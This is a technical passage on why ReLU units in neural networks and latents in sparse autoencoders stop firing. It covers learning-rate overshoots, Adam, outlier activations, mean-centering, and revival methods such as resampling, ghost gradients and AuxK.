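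A rarely active unit learns slowly, and learning stops only if the unit never activates. Douglas and Yu analysed a single ReLU unit and found that, near the solution, each step multiplies most of the error in its weights by about 1 − ηp, where η is the learning rate and p is the fraction of inputs that activate the unit. A unit that is on for 5% of inputs therefore takes about ten times as long to converge as one that is on for 50%.

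Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Synaptic Stripping*, also distinguish dead units from frozen ones, which are active but get no gradient because the network's error is already very small. They identify dead units by their outputs because the gradients of the two kinds look the same.

A layer is dead if all of its units are dead. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, call a whole network dead if its last layer is dead. In a plain stack of ReLU layers, this always happens once any earlier layer dies. A unit or network that is dead before the first training step is called born dead.

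### Why a dead unit stops learning

As shown earlier, the slope of the activation function is a factor in the gradient that each input contributes to a unit's incoming weights and bias. In a dead unit that slope is 0 on every training input, so the average gradient over the training set is also 0. The outgoing weights stop learning too, because their gradients are proportional to the unit's output, which is also 0.

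Weight decay still changes a dead unit's weights, but if it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, the pre-activation shrinks by that factor too and keeps its sign, so the unit stays dead. If the decay applies only to the weights, the unit can eventually turn on again, but only if its bias is positive.

Otherwise, a dead unit can revive only through changes in earlier layers. Those layers still learn through the active units in the same layer as the dead one, and as they change, so do the dead unit's inputs. A unit in the first hidden layer takes its inputs directly from the data, so if it is dead on every example, it stays dead until the data change.

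Units also cannot revive if a whole layer dies in a network without skip connections. No gradient gets past the dead layer, so nothing below it changes, and the layers above it receive the same zeros whatever the input. The network's output is then a constant, and training can only adjust that constant. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, proved this for networks that are dead at initialization, with any loss and any gradient-based training method. With a squared-error loss the network ends up predicting the average target, and with an absolute-error loss it predicts the median. Rister and Rubin point out that residual connections let the signal bypass a dead layer, though they don't stop units from dying.

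Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured how often dead units recover in the residual network ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR10. With the optimizer Adam, over 99% of the units that died were still dead at the end of training, compared with about 75% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Most revivals happened when the learning rate dropped, and most revived units soon died again.

### How a single step can kill a unit

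Suppose a unit has two inputs that always lie between 0 and 1, two weights of 0.5, and a bias of 0.1. On the input (0.1, 0.2), its pre-activation is 0.25. The network's error on this input is large, with ∂L/∂h = 5, so the gradients are 0.5 and 1 for the weights and 5 for the bias.

| | Before the step | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
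| Second weight | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.05 | −2.4 |
| Pre-activation on (0.1, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.198 | −2.375 |
| Largest possible pre-activation | 1.1 | 1.035 | −2.15 |

The small step lowers the unit's output a little, as intended. The large step kills the unit, because even the input (1, 1) now gives a pre-activation of −2.15. Most of the drop here comes from the change in the bias. The bias gradient doesn't shrink when the inputs are small, and reducing the bias lowers the pre-activation on every input by the same amount. Any learning rate above about 0.17 would have killed this unit.

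The unit is now permanently dead if its two inputs are raw data. If they come from an earlier layer, it would activate again once the first input exceeded 9.6, nearly ten times its previous maximum.

Negative weights can also keep a unit inactive, even without a strongly negative bias. In the networks that Whitaker and Whitley examined, dead units typically had weights skewed towards negative values. An earlier ReLU layer never outputs negative values, so a unit that takes its inputs from one can't activate if all its weights are negative and its bias isn't positive.

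### Gradient noise and Adam

Units can also die through many small steps. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch, so every step contains some noise. The noise moves the weights of living units at random and can carry a unit into the dead region. A dead unit gets no gradient and hence no noise, so it can't drift back out.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues describe this with a deliberately crude model, in which a single number starts at w₀ > 0, moves at random and stops for good when it reaches zero. The probability that it is still moving after t steps is

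P(alive) = erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function. With w₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, this gives 68% after 100 steps, 38% after 400 and 8% after 10,000. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the training time. The model leaves out the useful part of the gradient, and it wrongly implies that every unit dies eventually. In the ResNet-18 runs, the number of dead units jumped early in training and then levelled off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues explain that the gradients fade as the training error approaches zero, which also removes the noise.

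They tested the role of noise more directly in small networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. When they updated the weights using only the noisy part of the SGD gradient, about as many units died as in ordinary training. When they applied Gaussian noise to all units, far fewer died, because the noise could also reactivate dead units. Applying it only to living units again produced many more deaths. These last two conditions differ only in whether dead units get noise, so the result is good evidence that the asymmetry matters.

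Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger regularization increased the number of dead units in ResNet-18. Widening the network raised the share of dead units, although the number of live units still grew.

Adam killed many more units than SGD with momentum. It changes each weight by

η m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸. If the gradient stays at the same value, m and √v are equal in size, so the weight moves by about η whether the gradient is 1 or 0.0001. Adam therefore makes full-sized steps even where the gradient is weak and mostly noise.

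The steps are larger still when a weight receives a gradient after a period with almost none, as happens in a unit that rarely fires. With the usual settings (0.9 for m and 0.999 for v), m jumps to 10% of the new gradient and √v to only about 3% of it. The weight moves by about 3.2η at once, and by about 32η in total over the following steps, even if no further gradient arrives. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that a larger ε would reduce the number of deaths, and note that reinforcement learning researchers already tend to use one, but they didn't test this.

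### Networks that are dead from the start

Very narrow, deep networks often die before training begins. Take one fixed, nonzero input, symmetric random weights and zero biases. Each unit in the first layer is off with probability 1/2, by the symmetry argument given earlier for the 50% sparsity at initialization. The n units have independent weights, so they are all off with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If at least one is on, the second layer also receives a nonzero input, and the same calculation applies to it. The signal survives all L hidden layers with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴸ, so the probability that it is lost somewhere is

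P(lost) = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴸ

| Units per layer | Chance of losing the signal in 20 layers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 93.1% |
| 5 | 47.0% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 100 | about 10⁻²⁹ |

Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) give this formula in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* and note that it is only an upper bound on the probability that the network is born dead. A born-dead network loses the signal from every input, but the formula also counts networks that lose the signal from one input and might still respond to another.

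Rister and Rubin's results imply that a network with 20 layers of three units each has at least a 3.6% probability of being born dead. They get this lower limit by counting only layers in which no weight is positive, since such a layer is off for every non-negative input. Lu, Shin and colleagues derived a much tighter lower limit for networks whose input is a single number. At this size it is 88%, so the true probability for those networks is between 88% and 93%.

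These probabilities agree well with training results. Only two ReLU units are needed to represent |x|, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). In the 2018 simulations, Lu and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden layers of two units each to reproduce |x|. About 90% of them predicted the same value for every x, regardless of the optimizer or standard initialization. The two bounds give an 87% to 92% chance that such a network is born dead, so nearly all of the failing networks were probably dead before training began.

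Widening the layers quickly reduces the risk that an entire network is born dead. Lu and colleagues showed in 2019 that log₂(L/δ) units per layer are enough to keep this risk below δ in a network with L layers. For 100 layers and a 1% risk, that is 14 units. Modern networks have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, so they are practically never born dead. Individual units can still start out nearly dead, as in the very deep networks that Luther and Seung studied.

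### Dead units in language models

Language models can work well even when many of their units appear to be dead. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU transformers with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, court opinions, medical abstracts and code, and recorded which MLP units fired. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units never fired.

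The silent units were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The other units in those layers tended to fire rarely. Many responded only to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of these token detectors. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has enough units to dedicate some to individual patterns and may leave others unused.

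They also acknowledge that some of the silent units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. A unit that fires on one token in 100 million has an 82% chance of staying silent for 20 million tokens, but it would fire about 1,000 times in a training set of 100 billion tokens and so would still be learning. Some other units in OPT fired only at the first few positions in a text, so they would also have looked dead in a sample that left out those positions.

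A transformer can use ReLU without having silent units on this scale. Li and colleagues found none in the first layer of T5, even though they checked far fewer tokens, which should make more units look dead.

We can't tell from the OPT results whether the silent units did harm. Voita and colleagues had no version of the same model with those units active for comparison, and the larger models, which had more silent units, were also more capable.

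### Lost capacity or free pruning

Whitaker and Whitley made such a comparison in smaller networks. After each pass through the training data, they removed the most negative 10% of the weights leading into each dead unit. When the inputs are non-negative, this can only raise the unit's pre-activation, so after enough rounds the unit usually turns on again. They trained fully connected networks with and without this procedure on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

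| Hidden layers and dataset | Dead units, ordinary training | Accuracy | Dead units, with revival | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256, CIFAR10 | 30 of 512 | 53.28% | 0 | 53.74% |
| 4 × 1,024, CIFAR10 | 2,610 of 4,096 | 55.04% | 53 | 54.67% |
| 8 × 1,024, CIFAR10 | 6,052 of 8,192 | 54.08% | 248 | 54.04% |
| 8 × 1,024, CIFAR-100 | 5,454 of 8,192 | 20.58% | 78 | 21.84% |

In the largest CIFAR10 network, 74% of the units died, and reviving almost all of them made no difference to accuracy. The 1.26-point gain in the last row was the largest of the 18 comparisons. Accuracy fell slightly in three of these comparisons, although Whitaker and Whitley conclude that it rose in every experiment. In vision transformers, their method raised accuracy by between 0.06 and 0.54 points on four datasets. They trained each model only twice and reported the better run, so the smaller gains could be due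 to chance.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues encouraged units to die instead of preventing it, because deleting a unit that always outputs zero, along with its weights, doesn't change the network's output on the data. They added noise to living units, regularized the scale factors in the normalization layers, and removed dead units during training. In ResNet-50, a larger residual network trained on ImageNet with Adam, this removed about 80% of the weights and cut training time by 19%. Accuracy was 71.52%, compared with 68.67% for the best competing method that removes whole units. The full network reached 74.98%. With SGD and momentum the advantage was much less consistent, and on one network the method did worse than its competitors at high sparsity.

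Removing a unit that has already died doesn't reduce accuracy, but killing extra units lowered it by 3.5 points compared with the full network. In ResNet-18, deleting dead units as soon as they appeared gave about the same accuracy as leaving them, so the few that would have revived evidently contributed little.

Each of these experiments used a fixed dataset. The case for harm is stronger when the task keeps changing, because a network may later need units that are useless for its current task, which is consistent with the pruning results. A dead unit gets no gradient, so it can't adapt unless the new inputs happen to activate it. Networks that learn a series of tasks, or learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. According to Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, several studies published between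 2021 and 2023 identified the build-up of dead units as one cause in some settings. They add that reinforcement learning often produces dead units quickly, because the data keep shifting.

### Preventing death at initialization

The simplest precaution is to start with positive biases. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations of the pre-activation lowers the chance that a unit is off only slightly, from 50% to 46%. A bias large enough to give much protection removes most of the initial zeros, and training can still lower the bias.

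Lu, Shin and colleagues proposed a subtler change. For each unit after the first layer, they randomly pick one incoming weight or the bias and draw it from a distribution with no negative values. They draw the others from distributions symmetric around zero. Since the inputs to these layers are never negative, this makes each unit more likely to be on. If it lowered the chance of being off from 1/2 to 1/4 in every layer after the first, the bound for three units and 20 layers would fall from 93% to 35%. The bound would still approach 100% as the network gets deeper. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025) tried a related asymmetric scheme in networks four units wide and saw far fewer dead networks, though some still died.

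Rister and Rubin use the data instead. Going through the layers in order, they take the training examples that have activated at least one unit in every layer so far, and count how many activate none in the next layer. If more than half activate none, they flip the sign of every weight and bias in that layer, which turns its units on for those examples. This takes about as much computation as one pass through the data, and guarantees that at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the examples gets through k layers. The guarantee is weak for a deep network, less than one in a million for 20 layers, but in simulations far more examples survived. The scheme protects layers rather than individual units, so a layer that passes the test can still contain dead units.

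Another option is to redraw some of the weights before training. Chen, Hao and He (2021), in *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, tested this on networks with ten hidden layers of two units each. When trained on |x|, 4.5% of networks with the usual ReLU initialization avoided collapsing to a constant, compared with 40.4% of those with their own initialization and seven rounds of redrawing. Too many rounds make almost all the weights positive, so the units are nearly always on and the network becomes almost linear.

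### Preventing death during training

Smaller steps reduce the risk of an overshoot but make training slower. A common compromise is a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first few passes through the data. In Whitaker and Whitley's vision transformers, a warm-up of five passes reduced the number of dead units from 2,787 to 1,511 on CIFAR10, and from 2,259 to 995 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the number fell only from 2,249 to 2,001.

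Batch normalization recentres each unit's pre-activations on every batch, so some are positive unless the learned shift is very negative. In the 2018 simulations, it kept deep, narrow networks from collapsing. Neither weight normalization, which only rewrites each weight vector as a length and a direction, nor dropout, which switches units off at random during training, did so. Batch normalization requires extra computation, and it doesn't rule out dead units, since ResNet-18 accumulated them despite using it.

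Researchers can also reset a dead unit's incoming weights to new random values during training. This loses nothing, because the old weights had no effect on the output, but the revived unit may disturb the layers above. Setting its outgoing weights to zero prevents this at first, and they can then grow as the unit becomes useful.

### Leaky ReLU

The most direct remedy is to change the activation function. *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Maas, Hannun and Ng, 2013) introduced the leaky rectifier, which outputs z when z is positive and 0.01z otherwise. Its slope is never zero, so a unit whose z is negative on every input still gets a gradient.

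The gradient is 100 times smaller than when the unit is on, so recovery can be slow. In the example above, the large step left the unit with a pre-activation of −2.15 on the input (1, 1). Suppose that increasing its output on this input would now reduce the loss, with ∂L/∂h = −5. At the same learning rate of 0.5, each step raises the pre-activation by 0.075, so the unit takes 29 steps to turn on again, while an ordinary ReLU would never recover.

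Maas and colleagues compared the two functions, along with tanh, on 300 hours of recorded telephone conversations. The networks had 2,048 units in each hidden layer and estimated which speech sounds were present, as part of a system that transcribed the words. The table gives the share of words the system got wrong.

| Hidden layers | Tanh | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7% | 25.7% | 25.6% |
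| 3 | 26.4% | 24.4% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 23.6% | 23.7% |

Both rectifiers clearly beat tanh, but they never differed from each other by more than 0.1 points. The leaky networks converged slightly faster. Maas and colleagues conclude that the zero gradients did not hinder training.

One likely reason is that few units were dead. In the last hidden layer of the four-layer ReLU network, the average unit was on for 11% of inputs, with a standard deviation across units of only 4 percentage points. A dead unit is 11 points below that average, so if more than about 13% of the units had been dead, the standard deviation would have exceeded 4 points. The layer was therefore sparse without relying on a small group of units that were often on, as in layer A at the start. Maas and colleagues used no regularization, so this is also an early example of a ReLU network reaching about 89% zeros without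 a penalty.

The leaky network had nearly the same activation frequencies, if we count a unit as inactive whenever its output is negative. But its units almost never output exactly zero. For example, a unit with a pre-activation of −2 outputs −0.02. The L0 is therefore the full width of the layer, and software can't skip the inactive units without changing the result.

Leaky ReLU doesn't guarantee that every unit is useful. A unit whose pre-activation is negative on all inputs multiplies it by 0.01, which makes it a weak linear unit. In the ResNet-18 experiments, networks with leaky ReLU also accumulated units whose outputs stayed close to zero, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues could prune units that were never positive in much the same way as dead ones. The leak lets the unit keep learning, but the gradient from the rest of the network still has to push its pre-activation back up. Sparse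 autoencoders can't use leaky ReLU because their codes need exact zeros.

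## Latents that never fire in sparse autoencoders

Latents in a sparse autoencoder die more easily than units in an ordinary network, and they have fewer ways to recover. A working latent is inactive on nearly all inputs, so a modest drop in its pre-activations can stop it from firing at all. An L1 penalty can cause such a drop. Under TopK, a latent can die even with positive pre-activations if they are never among the k largest. Because the dictionary is overcomplete, the live latents can often reconstruct the input fairly well, so the loss may rise only slightly when a latent dies.

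An SAE also has no earlier layers whose training could revive a dead latent, because its inputs come from a finished network whose weights stay fixed. There is one partial exception. Many SAEs subtract the decoder's offset c from the input before encoding it, which changes the encoder to

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

All latents share c, and training continues to update it while some of them are dead. A change in c can therefore raise a dead latent's pre-activation back above zero, even though the latent's own weights and bias get no gradient.

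The share of dead latents varies widely between models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same design and settings on many models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, a language model, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. If 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, it can give at most 9,600 features their own latent. The live latents may then each have to mix several features, which SAEs are meant to prevent.

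### How long a latent has to stay silent

As with ordinary units, the number of latents counted as dead depends on the sample. Simon and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples, but use 256,000 examples during training. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Another common cut-off is a firing rate below 1 in 10 million tokens. The table gives the chance that a latent with a known firing rate never fires in a sample.

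| True firing rate | 100,000 examples | 256,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 8% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 77% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents that each fire on one token in a million. About 900 of them would count as dead after 100,000 tokens, and probably none after 10 million. Using a cut-off on the firing rate takes even more data. A latent that fires on exactly 1 in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so measuring that rate requires a sample several times larger.

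The examples also differ between papers. They can be pieces of words, patches of an image, amino acids in a protein or whole medical passages, and there is no standard way to convert a number of one into an equivalent number of another. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the dictionaries are the same size.

A small sample can still be enough for a particular question. In the SAEs of Simon and colleagues, the share of dead latents levelled off at around 100,000 examples, which suggests that few of the silent latents would fire on a larger sample. This may not hold for a very large dictionary trained on language, where many latents could represent rare topics.

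### The constant part of a pre-activation

Simon and colleagues started out with the hypothesis that something in the activations was disrupting training. They found instead that in the worst layers most latents were dead before the first training step. The cause is the average input. Let μ be the average of x over the data. If b and c start at zero, a latent with encoder direction w has the pre-activation

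z = w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second varies. Suppose one entry of x is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent that gives the large entry a weight of 0.01 gets a constant +10 from it, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. If w has length 1, all the other entries together add a term with a standard deviation of only about 1. The first latent therefore fires on every input, and the second never fires.

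Layers with many dead latents do contain a few entries like this, large and nearly constant across all tokens. To measure how much they matter, the paper defines outlier severity as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual entries. At γ = 0 the inputs average zero, and when γ is large the constant term dominates.

The share of latents that start out dead follows from γ alone. Encoder weights usually start as random directions of length 1. In d dimensions, the product of such a direction with the fixed vector μ is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. This describes how the constant term varies from latent to latent. The second term varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. In a normal distribution, about one draw in 100,000 is more than 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. If a latent's constant term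 is below −4.26‖σ‖/√d, we therefore expect fewer than one of 100,000 inputs to turn it on. The probability that a random latent is that unlucky is

P(never on) = Φ(−C/γ), with C ≈ 4.26

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to models of any width. The sample size matters little. At γ = 5, going from 10,000 examples to a million would lower the predicted share only from 23% to 17%.

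TopK sets a higher bar. When γ is large, the constant terms differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents come out on top for every input. With k = 64 and n = 8,192 latents, a latent needs a constant term about 2.42 standard deviations above average to be in that group. Call this number t_k, defined by Φ(t_k) = 1 − k/n. A latent with a somewhat lower constant term can still get in on its best input, which gives

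P(never selected) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

| γ | Never on, ReLU | Always on, ReLU | Never selected, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 50% | 99.2% |

The always-on column follows from symmetry, since w and −w are equally likely starting directions. The TopK column includes latents that are never positive, and the approximation is close only above γ = 3, so the 3% is a rough figure.

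An untrained ReLU encoder with zero biases has the usual activation sparsity of 50% at every γ. But at γ = 15, 78% of its latents are stuck on or off regardless of the input. Luther and Seung found the same pattern in very deep ReLU networks. In the limit, a TopK encoder selects the same 64 latents for every input, as in layer B.

On synthetic data, where Simon and colleagues could set γ directly, the ReLU formula closely matched the observed death rates. They then tested both formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialization was 0.82 for latents that were never on and 0.89 for latents that were never selected. A correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the layers by γ also ordered them by their share of dead latents. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so the 454 layers amount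 to far fewer than 454 independent tests.

The ReLU formula sometimes predicts too many dead latents, because real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the largest value of the varying term was typically 8 standard deviations above its mean, instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, so some latents that the formula predicted would be dead still fired.

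For these correlations, γ was measured on activations rescaled so that all tokens have the same size. Making a token larger doesn't change which pre-activations are positive or how they rank, but a few very large tokens inflate σ and make γ look too small. Without the rescaling, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, an image model, was −0.61, so layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents.

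### Which latents recover during training

An SAE can learn to remove the constant term by moving c towards μ, but in practice this often takes too long. To study the recovery, Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 50 dimensions and 100 known features, five of which were active in each example. They separately tracked latents whose pre-activations were sometimes positive but never among the top k, and latents whose pre-activations were always negative.

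At γ = 20, the outranked latents recovered within about 200,000 steps. At first, only the latents that point along μ are selected, and they grow until they can reconstruct μ. Then their activations shrink, the threshold for selection drops, and other latents are selected too.

The negative latents recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. Only a change in c can make them recover. With c frozen, the outranked latents recovered almost as before, but none of the negative latents did. This is good evidence that the two groups depend on different parameters to recover.

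| γ | How much of μ the offset c had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50 to 70% after 2 million steps |

The offset c learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient on an encoder weight is proportional to the input entry it multiplies, so an entry of 1,000 makes the gradient 1,000 times larger than an entry of 1 would. The gradient on c has no such factor. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct μ first, which leaves little error to move c toward μ. With the latents frozen and only c training, c reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps. When the latents trained alongside it, c had reached only 87% after a million steps.

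The falling bar also kills some latents, because activations shrink and some latents that were on drop below zero and join the negative group. At γ = 20 these new deaths cancelled half of the recoveries, and at γ = 30 nearly all of them, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed. The same thing happened in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, where the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points and the share of negative latents rose by 76 while the bar was falling.

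Recovery depends on the actual length of μ as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, in line with the formula. But μ is about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3, so c had to move much farther. After the same amount of training, 98% of the latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

### Subtracting the mean in advance

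One fix is to start c at μ, which is called mean-centering. This removes the constant term before training begins and adds no computation once the SAE is running. On ESM3, it cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to almost zero, and on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Mean-centering changes only the suspected cause, so these drops are stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations are.

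Centering also made the SAEs more useful. For ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted the biological concepts, out of 187 known ones, that at least one latent reliably detected.

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts, without centering | Concepts, with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Centering made little difference for GPT-2 and other models whose γ was already low.

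Subtracting the mean can center the data poorly in some image and language models, because a few tokens have enormous activations that pull the mean far away from everything else. These tokens hardly move the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. In a layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, 92% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median.

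Evo1, a DNA model, was the one case where centering wasn't enough at the middle layers the researchers normally used. Centering reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. Latents that happen to point along those directions have much larger pre-activations than the others, so the autoencoder selects them nearly every time.

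PCA whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, reduced the share of latents that never fire at initialization to zero. It also changes the task, because the SAE must reconstruct the low-variance directions as accurately as the high-variance ones. Wang and colleagues instead point the initial weights along the high-variance directions, without changing the data. On Evo1, that worked only with one or two directions, which puts the initial weights of all 8,192 latents on a line or in a plane.

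Centering also doesn't prevent deaths caused by training. In a centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, no latents were dead from a mean offset at the start, but the strongest L1 penalty killed about 80% of them. Too high a learning rate could do similar damage.

### Methods for reviving latents

Most older methods try to fix dead latents during training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used resampling, which replaces the weights of dead latents. At set points in training, they identified the latents that had not fired for a long stretch. They ran the SAE on a large sample of inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, favouring inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. They pointed the latent's decoder vector in the direction of that input and set its encoder weights to a scaled-down copy of the same vector, so that the latent would respond to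 similar inputs, but only weakly at first. They also set its bias to zero and reset the Adam optimizer's running averages for it.

Resampling moves the latent to a place where it fires, and the ordinary reconstruction gradient alone then trains it. It works best on centered data. At γ = 5, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, because both consist mostly of μ. Without centering, the new latents would be near copies of one another and would fire on almost everything. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by initializing c at the average activation.

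Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton proposed in 2024, leave the weights in place and add a term to the loss. After the usual forward pass, a second pass uses only the dead latents, with e^z in place of ReLU, to predict the error x − x̂. The added term penalizes mistakes in that prediction. The slope of e^z is positive everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets some gradient. But the slope falls from 0.37 at z = −1 to 0.00005 at z = −10. Simon and colleagues suspect that this drop is why ghost gradients didn't help latents that a large mean had silenced, though the method helped somewhat with latents that had died under a strong L1 penalty.

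Gao and colleagues introduced AuxK, which also trains dead latents on the error. On each input, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, applies ReLU, and decodes the result into a prediction ê of the error e = x − x̂. It adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small coefficient, usually 1/32. Suppose AuxK selects a single dead latent with a pre-activation of 0.4 and a decoder direction d of length 1, and the error has a component of 0.9 along d. The gradient on the pre-activation is 2 × (0.4 − 0.9) / 32, or about −0.03, so training raises the pre-activation. The decoder direction also gets a gradient. If the pre-activation were −0.4, ReLU would output zero and neither would get a gradient from this term.

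AuxK can therefore help latents that are outranked but not latents that are always negative. Yet in the experiments of Simon and colleagues, it mainly reduced the number of negative latents. The outranked latents recovered at about the same speed with or without it, but AuxK held them above zero while the bar for selection was falling, which prevented many of the new deaths described above. For γ between 10 and 20, many latents that would otherwise have died permanently recovered fully with AuxK. At γ = 30 and above, most negative latents had been negative from the start, and AuxK did little for them. In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering.

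Encoder-bias initialization, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), sets each latent's bias before training so that the latent fires at a chosen rate. One way is to compute the latent's pre-activations on a sample of data, find the value that only the chosen share exceeds, and set the bias to its negative. If the pre-activations are centred on −10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target rate is 1%, that value is about −7.7, so the bias becomes +7.7. For a latent centred on +10, the bias would be about −12.3.

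This corrects both dead and always-on latents, which the ordinary gradient then trains. The guarantee is weaker in a TopK SAE, because a latent with a positive pre-activation may still not be among the k largest.

Some SAEs need none of these methods. Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that fewer than 1% of latents in their language-model SAEs were dead at the end of training, so they used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. They raised the L1 penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, limited the size of each gradient, and lowered the learning rate towards the end.

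### Fewer dead latents and better dictionaries

Reviving latents doesn't always improve an SAE. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK SAEs for medical search. A text-embedding model turned each question and passage into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and the SAE turned that vector into a code with 9,216 latents. The search ranked passages by how closely their codes matched the question's. The paper counts a latent as dead if it fired on none of the 244,600 passages and none of the training questions.

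| k | Dead latents without AuxK | Dead latents with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 184 (2.0%) |
| 256 | 374 (4.1%) | Not tested |

The figure of 38 is an average over three runs with a margin of error of 116, but the drop from 2,713 is far too large to be chance. Search results on the training dataset were about the same with AuxK as without it. In ten comparisons on other datasets, seven were about the same and three were worse with AuxK. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100.

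Bouchacourt and Brison had started c at the geometric median, so a large mean probably did not kill these latents. More latents died as k fell, which suggests competition for places in the code. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, saw a similar pattern in TopK SAEs trained on the weather model GraphCast. With AuxK, the sparser SAEs took longer to clear their dead latents, and some never cleared all of them.

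Latents revived by AuxK may mostly fit what the other latents fail to reconstruct, which needn't be useful for search. Centering did improve the SAEs for ESM3, but it affects every latent from the start. Rescaling all of ESM3's tokens to the same size reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, yet the SAE found fewer biological concepts than the untreated one with about 75% dead.

A low count of dead latents can also come with poor sparsity. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but their L0 was above 640 when the target was 64.

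### Latents that fire very rarely

With real data, nobody knows whether a latent that never fires is useless or would fire on a rare feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made this easier to judge by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, so there were four features for every latent.

One type, the Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct the input several times, first using only the first part of its dictionary and then using progressively longer parts. It learned the features best overall but did worse when L0 was low, apparently because many of its latents were dead. Some of these "dead" latents did fire in a sample of a million inputs, but very rarely.

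Those latents are unlikely to detect rare features. The rarest features in the benchmark fire on about 1 in 2,000 inputs, so a latent that tracked one of them would fire about 500 times in a million inputs. In a language model, a real feature might appear once in several million tokens, so the same firing rate would be much weaker evidence that a latent doesn't detect a rare feature.

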